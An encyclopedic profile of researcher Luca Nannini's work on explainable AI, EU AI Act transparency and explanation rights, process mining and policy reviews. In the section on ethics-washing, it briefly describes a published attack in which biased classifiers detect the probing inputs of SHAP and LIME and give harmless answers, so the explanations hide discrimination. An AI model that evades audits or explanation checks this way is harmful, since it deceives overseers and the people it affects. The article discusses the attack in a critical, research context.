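# Luca Nannini: work on explainable AI, regulation and European standards

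## Education, industrial doctorate and career

Luca Nannini researches explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), which aims to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people, and the European rules for such systems. He came to the subject from the humanities, took a doctorate at the University of Santiago de Compostela while working for the Spanish IT company Minsait, and now helps write the technical standards that support the EU's law on AI. Much of his work examines what laws require when they call for an explanation of an AI system, and whether anyone can provide it. For example, an employer who uses AI to reject an applicant may have to explain the decision to that person, but even the engineers who built the system may be unable to explain it.

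### Basic terms

Interpretability, explainability and transparency recur in Nannini's work with distinct meanings, though many texts use them interchangeably. Interpretability is a property of the system: how far a person can directly understand the way it turns inputs into outputs. It is high for a short decision tree and very low for a deep neural network. Explainability is the ability to communicate useful information about how a complex system works to a given person for a given purpose. It depends on the audience, so the same system may be explainable to the engineer who debugs it but not to the applicant it rejected. Transparency is the disclosure of information about a system, and a company can disclose a great deal without improving anyone's understanding.

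The main law in question is the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. A system is high-risk if its use falls under the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives software that screens CVs or assesses creditworthiness as examples, while an ordinary customer service tool mostly has lighter transparency duties. The Act gives one set of duties to the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and another to the deployer, who uses it in their work.

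The Act's requirements are general, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission requests these technical standards, European standards bodies write them, and the EU then cites them in its Official Journal. A provider who follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

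### From semiotics to computer science

According to his profile at the University of Twente, Nannini took a BA in Humanities at the University of Florence in 2017, went on exchange to Nanyang Technological University in Singapore in 2018, and completed an MA in Cognitive Semiotics at Aarhus University in Denmark in 2019. Cognitive semiotics is the study of how people make meaning out of signs, and it influenced his later work. His doctoral thesis, *Explainability in Process Mining* (Nannini, 2024), opens with a long passage from the semiotician Juri Lotman. Lotman argues that a culture that writes down its own grammar and laws becomes more organised but loses some flexibility, an idea relevant to the standards Nannini went on to write.

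After Aarhus, Nannini took a Marie Curie post, an EU-funded research position, in the training network NL4XAI (Natural Language for Explainable AI). He described the network in a 2022 interview with Benjamin Mueller, *5 Q's for Luca Nannini, Explainable AI researcher*. The network trained 11 early-stage researchers at European universities and companies, and divided the work into four packages, ordered from the back end of a system to the front. The first covered new XAI techniques designed around people, the second covered natural language processing and generation, and the third covered argumentation, meaning explanations in the form of narratives or dialogues. Nannini belonged to the fourth, on the usability of interfaces that combine several media, such as text and charts.

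The post was also an industrial doctorate, in which a company employs the student and a university supervises the research. Minsait employed Nannini as a data analyst in Madrid. Senén Barro and Alejandro Catalá advised the thesis at CiTIUS, the University of Santiago de Compostela's research centre for intelligent technologies. In the acknowledgements, Nannini also thanks Hitoshi Yano, who supervised the work day to day at Minsait, and the groups that hosted research stays at Twente and Delft University of Technology.

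Nannini's work at the company began with language technology products and turned towards law during the doctorate. In the same period, Nannini took a policy course at the Center for AI and Digital Policy in Washington and contributed to its 2022 index of national AI policies. By April 2024, the doctoral project was informing Minsait's AI governance team, which advised outside clients on EU regulation.

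### Process mining, with an example

The thesis applies explainable AI to process mining, a family of techniques that reconstruct how an organisation really works from the records its software leaves behind. The basic unit is the event. Nannini defines it as a set of four things: an activity, a timestamp, a case identifier, and a function that holds any further attributes, such as the supplier or the amount. All the events of one case, in order of time, make up a trace, and a collection of traces makes up an event log. Here is an invented log for two purchases:

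| Case | Activity | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | Create purchase order | 2 March |
| 101 | Record goods receipt | 6 March |
| 101 | Supplier creates invoice | 7 March |
| 101 | Clear invoice | 12 March |
| 102 | Create purchase order | 2 March |
| 102 | Supplier creates invoice | 4 March |
| 102 | Set payment block | 5 March |
| 102 | Record goods receipt | 16 March |
| 102 | Remove payment block | 23 March |
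| 102 | Clear invoice | 24 March |

Process discovery turns such a log into a diagram. The simplest kind, a directly-follows graph, has one node per activity and an arrow from A to B wherever B comes immediately after A in some trace. In this log, two arrows leave "Create purchase order" because the second supplier sent the invoice before the goods. Conformance checking compares the log with a rule. If company policy requires goods to arrive before the invoice, case 102 breaks it. Process enhancement means finding something to improve, and the obvious candidate is the week between the arrival of the goods and the removal of the payment block. Predictive monitoring uses past cases to estimate how a running case will end, for instance whether invoice 103 will miss its deadline.

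Opacity does the most damage in prediction. A manager can follow a small diagram, but a neural network may return only a probability. One common remedy is a feature attribution method such as SHAP, which assigns each input a share of the prediction. It might show that most of invoice 103's risk score comes from the identity of the supplier. The clerk handling the invoice then knows what influenced the prediction but not what to do about it. A counterfactual explanation would help more. It might show that the model would have predicted payment on time if the warehouse had recorded the goods by 10 March.

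### The 2024 thesis

Nannini complains that explainable AI researchers have produced accurate explanation techniques that organisations do not adopt. The first evidence is a systematic review of 45 studies on explainable AI in process mining. Most dealt with prediction and relied on feature attribution. Causal explanations were much rarer, and most authors tested their methods on public benchmark data rather than logs from real organisations. Only about a third of the studies put their explanations into an interactive interface, tool or demonstration.

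The second piece of evidence is a study of practitioners, most of whom had experience as process mining consultants. Nannini sent a 34-question survey to 640 people, received 54 replies, and followed up with group interviews in February 2023. Of the respondents, 23 gave clients no guarantee that the estimates in an analysis were explainable, 15 explained them if the client asked, and 7 preferred models that were interpretable to begin with.

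Explaining a process to clients takes some tact. Thirty-two respondents reported that clients typically discover some or severe inconsistencies between the process they believed they were running and the one in the log. One interviewee's advice was to "de-personalize the analyses", so that the findings concern the situation and nobody feels accused. Interviewees also repeatedly raised problems that no explanation algorithm can fix, such as data scattered across unconnected systems.

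Survey respondents ranked six ways of delivering explanations by efficiency. Direct consultancy came first, and 82% placed question-answering systems such as chatbots fifth or sixth, which fits poorly with the premise of NL4XAI. However, the survey predates the interviews of February 2023, so respondents were probably judging older and much less capable chatbots.

The study's response rate was only 8.44%, but its lack of client interviews is a bigger weakness. Nannini had planned to interview clients as well but could not reach them, partly, he suspects, because companies treat their use of process mining as a trade secret. The thesis therefore relies on the consultants who sell to clients for its account of what clients need, and it is not known whether the clients understood the explanations they received.

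From this material Nannini builds a framework for deciding who should get which explanation. It distinguishes three groups of actors: the providers and deployers of a system, the oversight bodies that check it, and the clients and other people whom the process affects. Each group has its own list of goals, and the lists conflict. The providers' list starts with protecting intellectual property, while clients want to contest decisions that affect their operations or their rights. The framework then works through six steps. For the clerk with invoice 103 they might go roughly like this:

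1. Ask people what they need explained, through interviews, surveys or old support tickets. Clerks report that they cannot act on the risk scores.
2. Settle the context. The clerk is an external user and needs an answer while the invoice is still open. An auditor would want a periodic record instead.
3. Choose the target of the explanation, which can be the data, the model or the business context. For the clerk it is the sequence of events in this one case.
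4. Choose the type. Nannini distinguishes descriptive explanations, contrastive ones that compare the case with an alternative, and teleological ones that relate an output to the organisation's goals. The clerk needs a contrastive one.
5. Build the tool and an interface in the clerk's own vocabulary.
6. Fit it into the organisation, with training and a gradual introduction.

This procedure is useful because of the order of its steps. A team that starts at step 5, as happened in much of the literature reviewed, ends up with whatever its favourite algorithm can produce. But the full framework has dozens of coded goals, benefits, risks and explanation types, so a small company might well give up before it reached the software.

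Nobody has yet shown that the procedure leads to better explanations. The thesis applies it to one hypothetical case, the treatment of patients with heart valve disease. The case draws on the work of inVerbis, a process mining company founded at CiTIUS. Doctors have to choose between open-heart surgery, a valve implant through a catheter, and no intervention, and patients can deteriorate while they wait. Nannini says pilot projects in real organisations would be a valuable next step.

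The thesis also has a chapter on regulation, and its conclusion anticipates most of the work that followed. Nannini argues that EU rules require extensive documentation from providers of high-risk systems, but that an individual's claim to an explanation lacks concrete standards. A provider could therefore meet the documentation requirements and still leave the affected person uninformed.

### Views in 2022

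Two years before finishing the thesis, Nannini set out some of its assumptions in the interview with Mueller. Asked about the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, he first questioned what makes AI desirable in this setting at all. For many problems, he said, a linear regression is enough, and then there is little to explain. Where a complex model is necessary, he said, its makers should ask why anyone needs an explanation, who will receive it and how it will help that person. He recommended the philosopher Paul Grice's "cooperative principle" as a guide to design, which meant finding out what is relevant to the listener and being concise. He also warned that explanations can mislead, since users tend to defer to a machine that sounds authoritative.

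Nannini said that people need not always "peek inside the black box" if they can establish trust by other provable means, such as reports on data and model quality, monitoring after a product reaches the market, and a clear allocation of responsibility. Some researchers, following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, want models that are interpretable by design. Others would rather validate AI systems by trial, as regulators validate drugs, and Nannini leaned towards this second group.

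This position is sensible for a regulator who must decide whether a system is fit for sale, but it is less useful to the person the system assesses. A validated credit model may be right about 95 applicants in 100, but a rejected applicant cannot tell from that figure whether she is one of the other five. She needs reasons specific to her case, if only to know what to dispute. Much of the legal debate about a right to explanation concerns this gap between assurance for the public and reasons for an individual.

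Mueller also asked about research that examines the individual neurons and weights of a network. Nannini called observing single neurons "quite unfeasible, if not completely useless" and preferred methods that estimate how much each input feature contributes to an output. He argued that the behaviour of a complex system is not the sum of its parts, so describing one part may explain nothing. He added that causal claims depend on counterfactuals, which, as the statistician Donald Rubin pointed out, we cannot always observe.

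The first reason is still a reasonable objection to studying single neurons, but a weaker one to studying a network's internals in general. The second is weaker than it looks. A doctor cannot give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at once, but an engineer can run the same input through a network twice, altering one component the second time, and compare the results. Interpretability research has also advanced since 2022, and by 2025 researchers could trace some of the intermediate steps by which a language model reached an answer, mostly by following patterns spread over many neurons. Such a trace may still mean little to a rejected loan applicant, which was Nannini's underlying point about the difference between interpretability and explainability.

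He was equally sceptical of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with abilities as broad as a human's. In 2022 he regarded speculation about when it would arrive as a form of technological determinism, which treats the present course of AI as unstoppable whatever societies decide. He preferred to ask whom such a system would serve and who would answer for its actions. Nannini and colleagues express some of the same scepticism in a footnote to their 2026 paper on AI agents. They distinguish full autonomy in carrying out a task from a system that changes its own goals without outside control, and they assign the latter to "the domain of science fiction".

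### Collaborators and present position

The thesis grew out of joint papers. Nannini wrote the 2023 review of explainability in AI policy with Agathe Balayn and Adam Leon Smith. Leon Smith remains a close colleague and is the second author of the 2026 paper, which lists both men at Piccadilly Labs. José M. Alonso-Moral and the advisers Barro and Catalá are co-authors of the 2024 article on putting explainable AI into practice under EU rules. In the thesis, Nannini thanks Alonso-Moral for sharing his passion for explainable AI.

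Two of Nannini's early papers are separate from his thesis and do not concern process mining. He co-wrote a 2022 paper on fairness and European values in AI regulation. A 2023 paper examined language models through "semantic capital", roughly the content people draw on to make sense of the world. Both suit his humanities background.

Nannini is currently affiliated with Piccadilly Labs, CiTIUS and the Association of AI Ethicists. The profile *Luca Nannini* from StandICT.eu, an EU programme that funds standards experts, lists him at Piccadilly Labs in Spain without a job title. He is a collaborating researcher in the postdoctoral category at Santiago, according to CiTIUS's *Luca Nannini*. Enrico Panai, another co-author of the 2026 paper, is president of the Association of AI Ethicists, according to AI Standards Hub's *Enrico Panai*.

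In November 2025 Nannini won the Young Researcher Award of CEN and CENELEC, two of the official European standards bodies, which is given for theses and other university research on standardisation. According to CEN-CENELEC's *The winners of the Standards+Innovation awards 2025 have been found!* (2025), the French standards body AFNOR nominated him, although he represents Italy in the standards working groups. In the citation, CEN and CENELEC praised his path from research in AI ethics to leadership in standardisation and mentioned his role as project leader on one of the standards for the AI Act. Because he contributes to their own programme, the prize is better evidence of his standing among standards writers than of how well the thesis's framework works.

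## How policy treats explainability and how researchers treat ethics

During his doctorate, Nannini led two literature reviews with similar results. In 2023, he, Agathe Balayn and Adam Leon Smith found that governments call for explainable AI without settling what counts as an explanation, who should receive it or how to check it. In 2024, he and two researchers who work in Pisa, Marta Marchiori Manerba and Isacco Beretta, found that explainability researchers often cite ethics as a reason for their work but seldom analyse it. In a third paper, he and Joshua Brand of Télécom Paris ask why an explanation would matter morally.

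### Policy in the EU, US and UK

In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) compared official documents from 2018 onwards from the EU, the US and the UK. They presented the paper at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The documents were communications (such as strategies and white papers), reports, regulations (including drafts) and technical standards. They left out passages where "explanation" meant one person justifying a business decision to another, as in an audit.

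The authors then did a thematic analysis, noting how each document dealt with explainability and related ideas such as transparency and trustworthiness. Next, they did a gap analysis, comparing these themes with research on algorithms, human-computer interaction and ethics to find where policy and research diverge. Their appendix lists 32 communications, reports and regulations. Only seven are regulations, and only three of those had become law, so the review mostly covers what governments said they intended to do.

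Nannini and colleagues traced the EU's AI Act from the Commission's proposal of April 2021 to a Council text of 25 November 2022. Article 13 of the proposal required a sufficient degree of transparency from high-risk systems. Parliament's legal affairs committee wanted much stronger wording, including a right to an explanation. The Council's version of Article 13 instead put more weight on detailed instructions for use, with illustrative examples and performance figures for particular groups. In Article 14, on human oversight, the Council made interpreting a system's characteristics optional rather than required. Nannini and colleagues concluded that the changes weakened explainability and favoured traceability and oversight over the demands of end-users.

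That conclusion needs qualification. The paper calls the November text the final draft, but the Council of the EU (2022) presented it as a compromise for ministers to adopt as their "general approach", or negotiating position. The European Commission's summary of the same text, *Council of EU*, describes an increase in transparency, for instance because some public bodies would have to register their high-risk systems in an EU database. Both readings can be right, since a register discloses that a system exists without helping anyone understand its decisions. The drafts also used "user" for the organisation that operates a system, now called the deployer. Article 13 had therefore never promised an explanation to a rejected job applicant, who had little to lose from the changes to it.

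The US had an early lead in research. The defence research agency DARPA announced the first funding programme for explainable AI in 2016, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two detailed reports in 2021. One sets out four principles: a system should give reasons for its outputs, people should be able to understand those reasons, the reasons should accurately reflect how the system works, and the system should operate only within its limits. The other reviews the psychology of explanation. It describes explanations as useful to developers debugging a system, and interpretations as useful to policymakers and general users. Nannini uses these terms differently and treats explainability as the concept that depends on the audience.

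Little of this detail reached the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that NIST published in January 2023. The framework lists explainability and interpretability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI and refers to the earlier reports, but it barely discusses methods or the needs of different users. Its practical half has four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), and explainability comes up mainly in one item under Measure. A general framework can reasonably leave detail to other documents, but a company that adopts this one cannot tell how much of the 2021 reports it should follow.

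The UK produced the most practical guidance. In 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, and the Alan Turing Institute published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, with separate parts for compliance teams, technical teams and management. Nannini and colleagues call it the first comprehensive technical report on the subject from any government. The two bodies also ran workshops and produced workbooks to help organisations apply it. But the document is only guidance, and Nannini and colleagues found no clear enforcement or standard behind it.

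### From vague wording to ethics-washing

Vague policy would do less harm if engineers had a standard way to explain a system. Nannini and co-authors argue that they have none, and that this gives companies room to mislead. They start from the lack of agreement on what makes a good explanation. Developers, auditors and rejected applicants need different explanations, and what each of them can use also depends on the field, their cultural background and their knowledge of AI. A legal duty to "explain" therefore leaves an engineer without a specification.

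The available methods are also unreliable. An explanation is unfaithful if it misrepresents how the model reached its output, and brittle if small or deliberate disturbances can change it. The paper cites a 2020 demonstration by Dylan Slack and colleagues, who attacked SHAP and a similar method, LIME. Both methods feed a model many artificially altered inputs and measure how its output changes. Slack and colleagues built biased classifiers that could detect these inputs and give harmless answers to them. The classifiers still discriminated against real people, but the explanations attributed their decisions to innocent factors. Methods can also be inconsistent. One might attribute a rejection to work experience while another attributes the same rejection to education.

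Even a faithful explanation may fail because people misread it. They tend to accept explanations that fit what they already believe, and they defer to machines. They also overestimate how well they understand a system after reading an explanation of it, an effect called the "illusion of explanatory depth".

Finally, the drafts left much of the choice of explanation to providers, who have reasons to avoid good ones. Good explanations take time and computing power, and a claimant might use one as evidence in court. Nannini and colleagues expect uninterested providers to pick the easiest option that looks compliant. This is ethics-washing, or claiming to follow ethical principles without acting on them. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that its model weighs many factors, including income and payment history, and that experts regularly check it for fairness. All of this may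 be accurate, but the applicant still would not know what counted against her or what to change.

Published experiments support the review's claims about unreliable methods and misreadings, but its claim about ethics-washing is a forecast from incentives, based partly on earlier work about fairness. The forecast is plausible, but the review does not document a company that used explanations for ethics-washing and cannot show how common the practice is.

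### Can a rule be flexible and enforceable?

The authors make four recommendations:

- Policymakers should define their terms, especially "end-user", which can mean the person who operates a system or anyone who receives an explanation.
- Rules should be flexible enough to keep up with research and specific enough to enforce.
- Researchers should work on the kinds of explanation that policy calls for, such as accounts of a system's purpose and design, as well as technical ones.
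- Regulators should prepare for generative models, which can produce explanations that are not factual.

The second recommendation sounds contradictory, and the paper gives no method for carrying it out. One solution is for the law to specify the required result and leave the technique open. For example, it could require lenders to name a change that would have led to approval, and an inspector could check the answer by running the altered application through the model. Such a rule would work for almost any model and any explanation technique.

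Under Regulation B, a US credit rule, a rejected applicant can obtain the specific principal reasons for the decision, and the lender may not simply reply that she failed to reach a qualifying score. This requirement dates from the 1970s, so it fell outside a review of AI policy since 2018. It does not guarantee faithful reasons, because a lender can still derive them with an unreliable method. But it shows that lawmakers can specify an explanation for one use before researchers agree on explanations in general.

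Lawmakers could also regulate the method. *Explainable AI Policy* argues that policy often overlooks the difference between post hoc explanations, which a separate technique produces for an opaque model, and ante hoc methods, which make the model understandable from the start. The paper proposes a taxonomy for choosing between them in a given context. Rules about the method would be easier to check than a general duty of transparency, but they would tie the law more closely to the current state of research.

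The final wording of the AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, combines a general duty with a detailed list. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and it must come with instructions for use. The instructions must always state the system's level of accuracy, but they need to describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output only "where applicable". The provider is the first to judge whether that applies, so some of the discretion that worried the authors remains. This information goes to the deployer, while a separate article deals with the affected person.

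Nobody has had to comply with Article 13 yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it applies from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Lawmakers cited the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for amending the Act. Leaving the specifics to standards keeps a law flexible, but companies have little guidance until the standards exist.

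Two other drafts in the review did not become law. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts order the disclosure of logs, documentation and datasets when someone claimed that a high-risk system had harmed them. In February 2025 the Commission announced its likely withdrawal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", as Verfassungsblog reported in *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The withdrawal notice appeared in the Official Journal on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). In the US, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 would have required companies to tell people which features contributed to a decision, but it lapsed when the Congress ended in January 2023, some months before the FAccT conference. Of the four texts that the review named as a possible first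 legal baseline for explanations, only the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, remain.

Nannini and colleagues warned that many of their documents were drafts and that later researchers should repeat the analysis. They also acknowledged that they covered only three jurisdictions, left out industry and civil society, and did not examine related law on trade secrets, privacy and online platforms. Their work is also hard to replicate, because they selected documents by relevance and availability and gave few details of how they identified themes. In *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation* (2025), Sloane and Wüllhorst used a larger sample of 129 regulations from Europe, the US and Canada.

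### Ethics in explainability research

Policymakers who look to research for a clearer account of what explanations are for often won't find one. In *Mapping the landscape of ethical considerations in explainable AI research*, Nannini, Marchiori Manerba and Beretta (2024) searched Scopus in June 2023 and found 410 papers that combined terms for explainable AI with terms for ethics. They excluded 173 after screening titles and abstracts. They then read the remaining 237 in full and excluded another 160, mostly because these discussed explainability or ethics without connecting the two.

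That left 77 papers. The reviewers scored each one from 1 to 5 for the depth of its ethical discussion and from 1 to 5 for its focus on ethics, and noted whether it used a specific ethical theory. They then assigned it to one of five classes:

| Class | Treatment of ethics | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mentions ethics without analysis | 29 | 38% |
| B | Discusses values such as fairness, but not thoroughly | 21 | 27% |
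| C | Analyses ethics systematically, without linking it to the design of a tool | 12 | 16% |
| D | Proposes a tool informed by ethics, with a weak link between the two | 9 | 12% |
| E | Builds a thorough ethical analysis into the design of a tool | 6 | 8% |

Fifty of the 77 papers fall into classes A and B. These papers typically mention ethics only in the abstract or introduction, as a motive for the work. Nannini and colleagues compare this habit to corporate ethics-washing, since an appeal to ethics can make existing practice look legitimate without changing it.

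The papers in Class E treat ethics more seriously. Julia Amann and colleagues assessed explainability in clinical decision support against four principles of medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Jean-Marie John-Mathews proposed judging explanations by their "denunciatory power", or how well they reveal unethical decisions. Regulators could use that idea against ethics-washing, because an explanation as vague as the bank's letter would score close to zero.

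Ethical theory can also change what an engineer builds, a choice that designers overlook when they write only that "ethics is important". Suppose a simplified explanation misstates how a model works but helps most applicants improve their next application. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, might accept it. A deontologist, who judges acts by duties such as truthfulness, would object even if every applicant were satisfied.

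The counts are less exact than they look. The review lists ten papers as examples of class D but counts nine, and it mentions one paper under both D and E. The reviewers resolved disagreements by discussion, but the review gives no figure for how often they agreed beforehand. It acknowledges that the scoring was partly subjective, that it may have missed work framed as "responsible" or "human-centred" AI, and that some journals leave little room for philosophy.

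A bigger problem is that the scheme ranks papers higher for naming a moral theory. A paper reporting a careful trial of whether explanations help people overturn wrong decisions could be put in a low class because it names no such theory. The review is therefore good evidence that explainability researchers seldom use moral philosophy, but weaker evidence that they neglect the people their systems affect.

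### Explanation as a moral duty

Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, offer the kind of ethical analysis that the 2024 review found to be rare. They argue that debate about explainable AI focuses too much on the right to receive an explanation. Any such right places a duty on somebody, and they hold that explanations have moral value because they help people fulfil their duties to one another.

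The argument draws on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. When a business owner asks a bank to judge her loan application on its merits, she appeals to a rule that she must also accept for herself. If she and the bank employee swapped places, he could make the same demand of her. Brand and Nannini call this reciprocity. It requires two people who can imagine themselves in each other's position and share reasons for what they do. They argue that an AI system cannot take part because it does not justify its actions by moral norms as people do and has none of the human vulnerability that shapes those norms.

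The duty to the applicant therefore stays with the employee, even when a model makes the recommendation. If he approves it without knowing the reasons for it, he can only tell her that the AI said so. In the authors' view, he has stopped acting as an agent and become an instrument of the system. An explanation lets him examine the model's reasons and adopt or reject them on their merits. This is a stricter requirement than Nannini set in the 2022 interview, when he was willing to accept quality reports and monitoring instead of an explanation in some cases.

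The argument only works if the explanation is faithful, and the authors concede that researchers still dispute whether post hoc methods can produce faithful explanations. Suppose the model rejected the business owner largely because of her postcode, but the explanation shown to the employee cites her debts. He finds the reason sound and passes it on to her in good faith. He feels like a responsible agent, but he has endorsed a decision whose real basis he would have rejected, and she will waste her appeal arguing about her debts. Without any explanation, he would at least have known that he was guessing. If reciprocity is the standard, a bank that cannot obtain faithful explanations should give its employees a model they can understand or let them decide without a model.

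## The right to an explanation in EU law and the risks of explanations

Brand and Nannini argue that a bank owes a loan applicant a reason for its decision. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether EU law entitles her to one. Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them, and Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (2024) reviews how scholars have read that phrase. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles, among others, hold that the phrase, read together with the safeguards the GDPR requires for such decisions, creates a binding right to an explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagree, because such a right appears only in the preamble and not in the binding articles. On their reading, people are entitled to learn how a system works in general but not why it decided their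 own case as it did.

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice largely agreed with Selbst and Powles in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. As Radtke explains in *Right to explanation*, the Court held that the information given to the customer must be relevant to the specific decision. Handing over the algorithm is neither necessary nor sufficient. A company may have to give a counterfactual explanation, which says how far a change in the customer's data would have led to a different result. If the customer needs the algorithm to check that explanation, a national court must weigh the interests of both sides and can inspect the algorithm without showing it to the customer.

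### How the right entered the AI Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no right to an explanation. Parliament's legal affairs committee proposed one in September 2022, and the Council left it out of its position two months later. Parliament adopted it as Article 68(c) in June 2023, and negotiators kept it in the talks that ended that December. A corrected text of April 2024 renumbered it as Article 86.

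Under the final wording, the deployer must clearly explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's "main elements". Parliament had asked for more, including the main parameters of the decision and the related input data. An employer might now argue that "insufficient experience" is a main element, without saying how the software measured experience.

Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of AI-assisted decisions that they may not have for purely human ones. The philosophers Fleur Jongepier and Esther Keymolen, whom Nannini includes in his review, want the same standard of justification for both. Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation because people need to know the reasons for decisions to represent their own interests, but this applies equally when a human recruiter rejects someone without explanation. A better argument for starting with AI is that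 one faulty model can repeat the same mistake across thousands of applications.

### Useful disclosure and confidentiality

The AI Act is one of several EU laws that call for explanations. In April 2024, *Operationalizing Explainable Artificial Intelligence in the European Union Regulatory Ecosystem* mapped such provisions in five legal texts: the GDPR, the AI Act, the proposed AI Liability Directive, the Digital Services Act for online intermediaries and the Digital Markets Act for dominant platforms. Nannini wrote the paper with his thesis advisers, Catalá and Barro, and with Alonso-Moral and Manuel Lama.

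Their table has 14 entries, each showing who explains to whom and whether the explanation concerns the data, the system's process or the business choices behind it. Article 68(c), now Article 86, is the only entry they marked as explicitly covering all three. Five of the six entries for the two platform laws concern explanations to regulators and auditors rather than users. They found no single meaning of explainability across the texts, which they attribute to the need to balance citizens' rights, business secrecy and innovation in different settings.

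To show how these interests conflict, they imagine a job platform that screens applicants with AI. An inspector may ask whether the system recommends jobs unevenly to different groups. Confidentiality is a small obstacle here, because the inspector has legal powers and keeps the answers private. The platform could use a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each input so the inspector can see what each one contributes. The authors concede this would not explain a complex neural network.

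Rejected applicants want to know what counted against them. The article suggests an interactive tool in which they change details of their profile and see how the result changes. But the platform may fear that such a tool will expose its design or help people game the system. It has even more reason for caution in court, where a good explanation of a discriminatory model is evidence against its owner.

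Companies have some grounds for this concern. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), an expert study of explanations under the GDPR, identified the main technical risk as reverse engineering, in which someone reconstructs a model from its explanations. The size of the risk depends on the format, because one letter to one applicant reveals very little, while a public tool that answers unlimited queries could reveal a lot. The study recommends using explanations with care and does not treat the risk as a reason to withhold them.

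Two of the article's legal points are out of date. Its court scenario relied partly on the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn. Nannini and colleagues also presumed that people using the GDPR would learn only about their personal data, not the system's rationale, but C-203/22 requires information about how the data led to the result.

### Five questions for a rejected applicant

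Nannini presented *Habemus a Right to an Explanation: So What?* ("habemus" is Latin for "we have") at the 2024 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society. He wrote the paper alone near the end of his doctorate. A flowchart in the paper reduces the application of Article 86 to five questions.

Suppose 300 people apply for an accounting job. Software scores their CVs, and a recruiter reads the 20 with the highest scores. One applicant ranks 140th, so nobody reads her CV.

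1. Is the system high-risk? Yes. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates.
2. Does an exemption apply? Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. A tool that converts CVs to a common format might qualify. The vendor may say that its scores are only preparatory too, but the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and scoring a candidate's suitability from her personal data is profiling.
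3. Is the effect serious? The decision must have legal effects or affect her to a similar degree, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Losing the chance of a job very probably qualifies. The GDPR's preamble mentions automated recruitment as an example of a decision with significant effects.
4. Does the GDPR already give her the right? Probably, because no human assessed her application. The employer cannot easily escape by pointing to the recruiter who chose among the top 20. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on it. She would therefore claim under the GDPR, since Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.
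5. Are trade secrets involved? The model's weights may be one, if they are valuable because the vendor keeps them secret. Nannini's flowchart treats this as a reason to control access to the secret, and does not say that the claim then fails. He also cites Dutch rulings of 2023 in which an appeal court held that Uber and Ola could not use trade secrecy to deny drivers access to their data. The employer could keep the weights confidential and still tell the applicant that two more years of audit experience would have put her in the top 20.

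The flowchart omits one limit that the IEEE article mentions: other EU or national laws can create exceptions to Article 86.

The fourth answer changes if the recruiter reads all 300 CVs and treats the score as one consideration among several. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those based "solely" on automated processing, so her claim becomes doubtful. Article 86 has no such condition and covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, so it is easier to use here. Radtke sees less room for Article 86 after C-203/22 because he thinks the two laws cover almost the same decisions. He expects Article 86 to matter mostly for explaining the AI system's role in the procedure. But his view gives too little weight to the word "solely", since an employer can keep a recruiter meaningfully involved and still rely on the software.

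It is less clear when she can use Article 86. *Article 113* still sets 2 August 2026 as the AI Act's general starting date, although the 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules for listed uses to December 2027. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the consolidated text, does not list Article 86 among the exceptions, so the right has applied since August. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so an employer could argue that no system yet counts as high-risk and the right does not yet cover any. Until a court or the Commission settles this, the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim.

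### The TEFT framework

The paper's main proposal is the Transparency-Explainability Functionality and Tensions (TEFT) framework. It uses nearly the same three groups as Nannini's thesis and covers what each wants from transparency, the downsides of pursuing that goal, and what could go wrong if the group succeeds or fails.

| | Providers and deployers | Oversight bodies | Affected people and civil society |
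|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stay competitive by limiting disclosure | Enforce the law without stifling innovation | Protect their rights through more disclosure |
| Benefit | Safer trade secrets, less work and less liability | Protection of rights alongside continued AI development | Enough knowledge to contest a decision |
| Cost | Reputation for neglecting rights | Auditors, experts and new institutions | Time and money to obtain explanations and appeal |
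| Harm if they succeed | Fines and bad publicity when a system does harm | Oversight so heavy that it discourages development | Too much information to find what matters |
| Harm if they fail | Leaked secrets, gaming and more liability | Inability to judge explanations, uneven enforcement | No useful explanation and no way to exercise their rights |

These burdens fall unevenly. Nannini notes that people from disadvantaged backgrounds may struggle more to understand or contest a decision, and that small companies find compliance harder to afford than large ones. The burden on oversight bodies has already affected the law. According to Ward in *The EU AI Act* (2026), an article from the law firm Burges Salmon, the 2026 postponement happened partly because member states were slow to designate their authorities.

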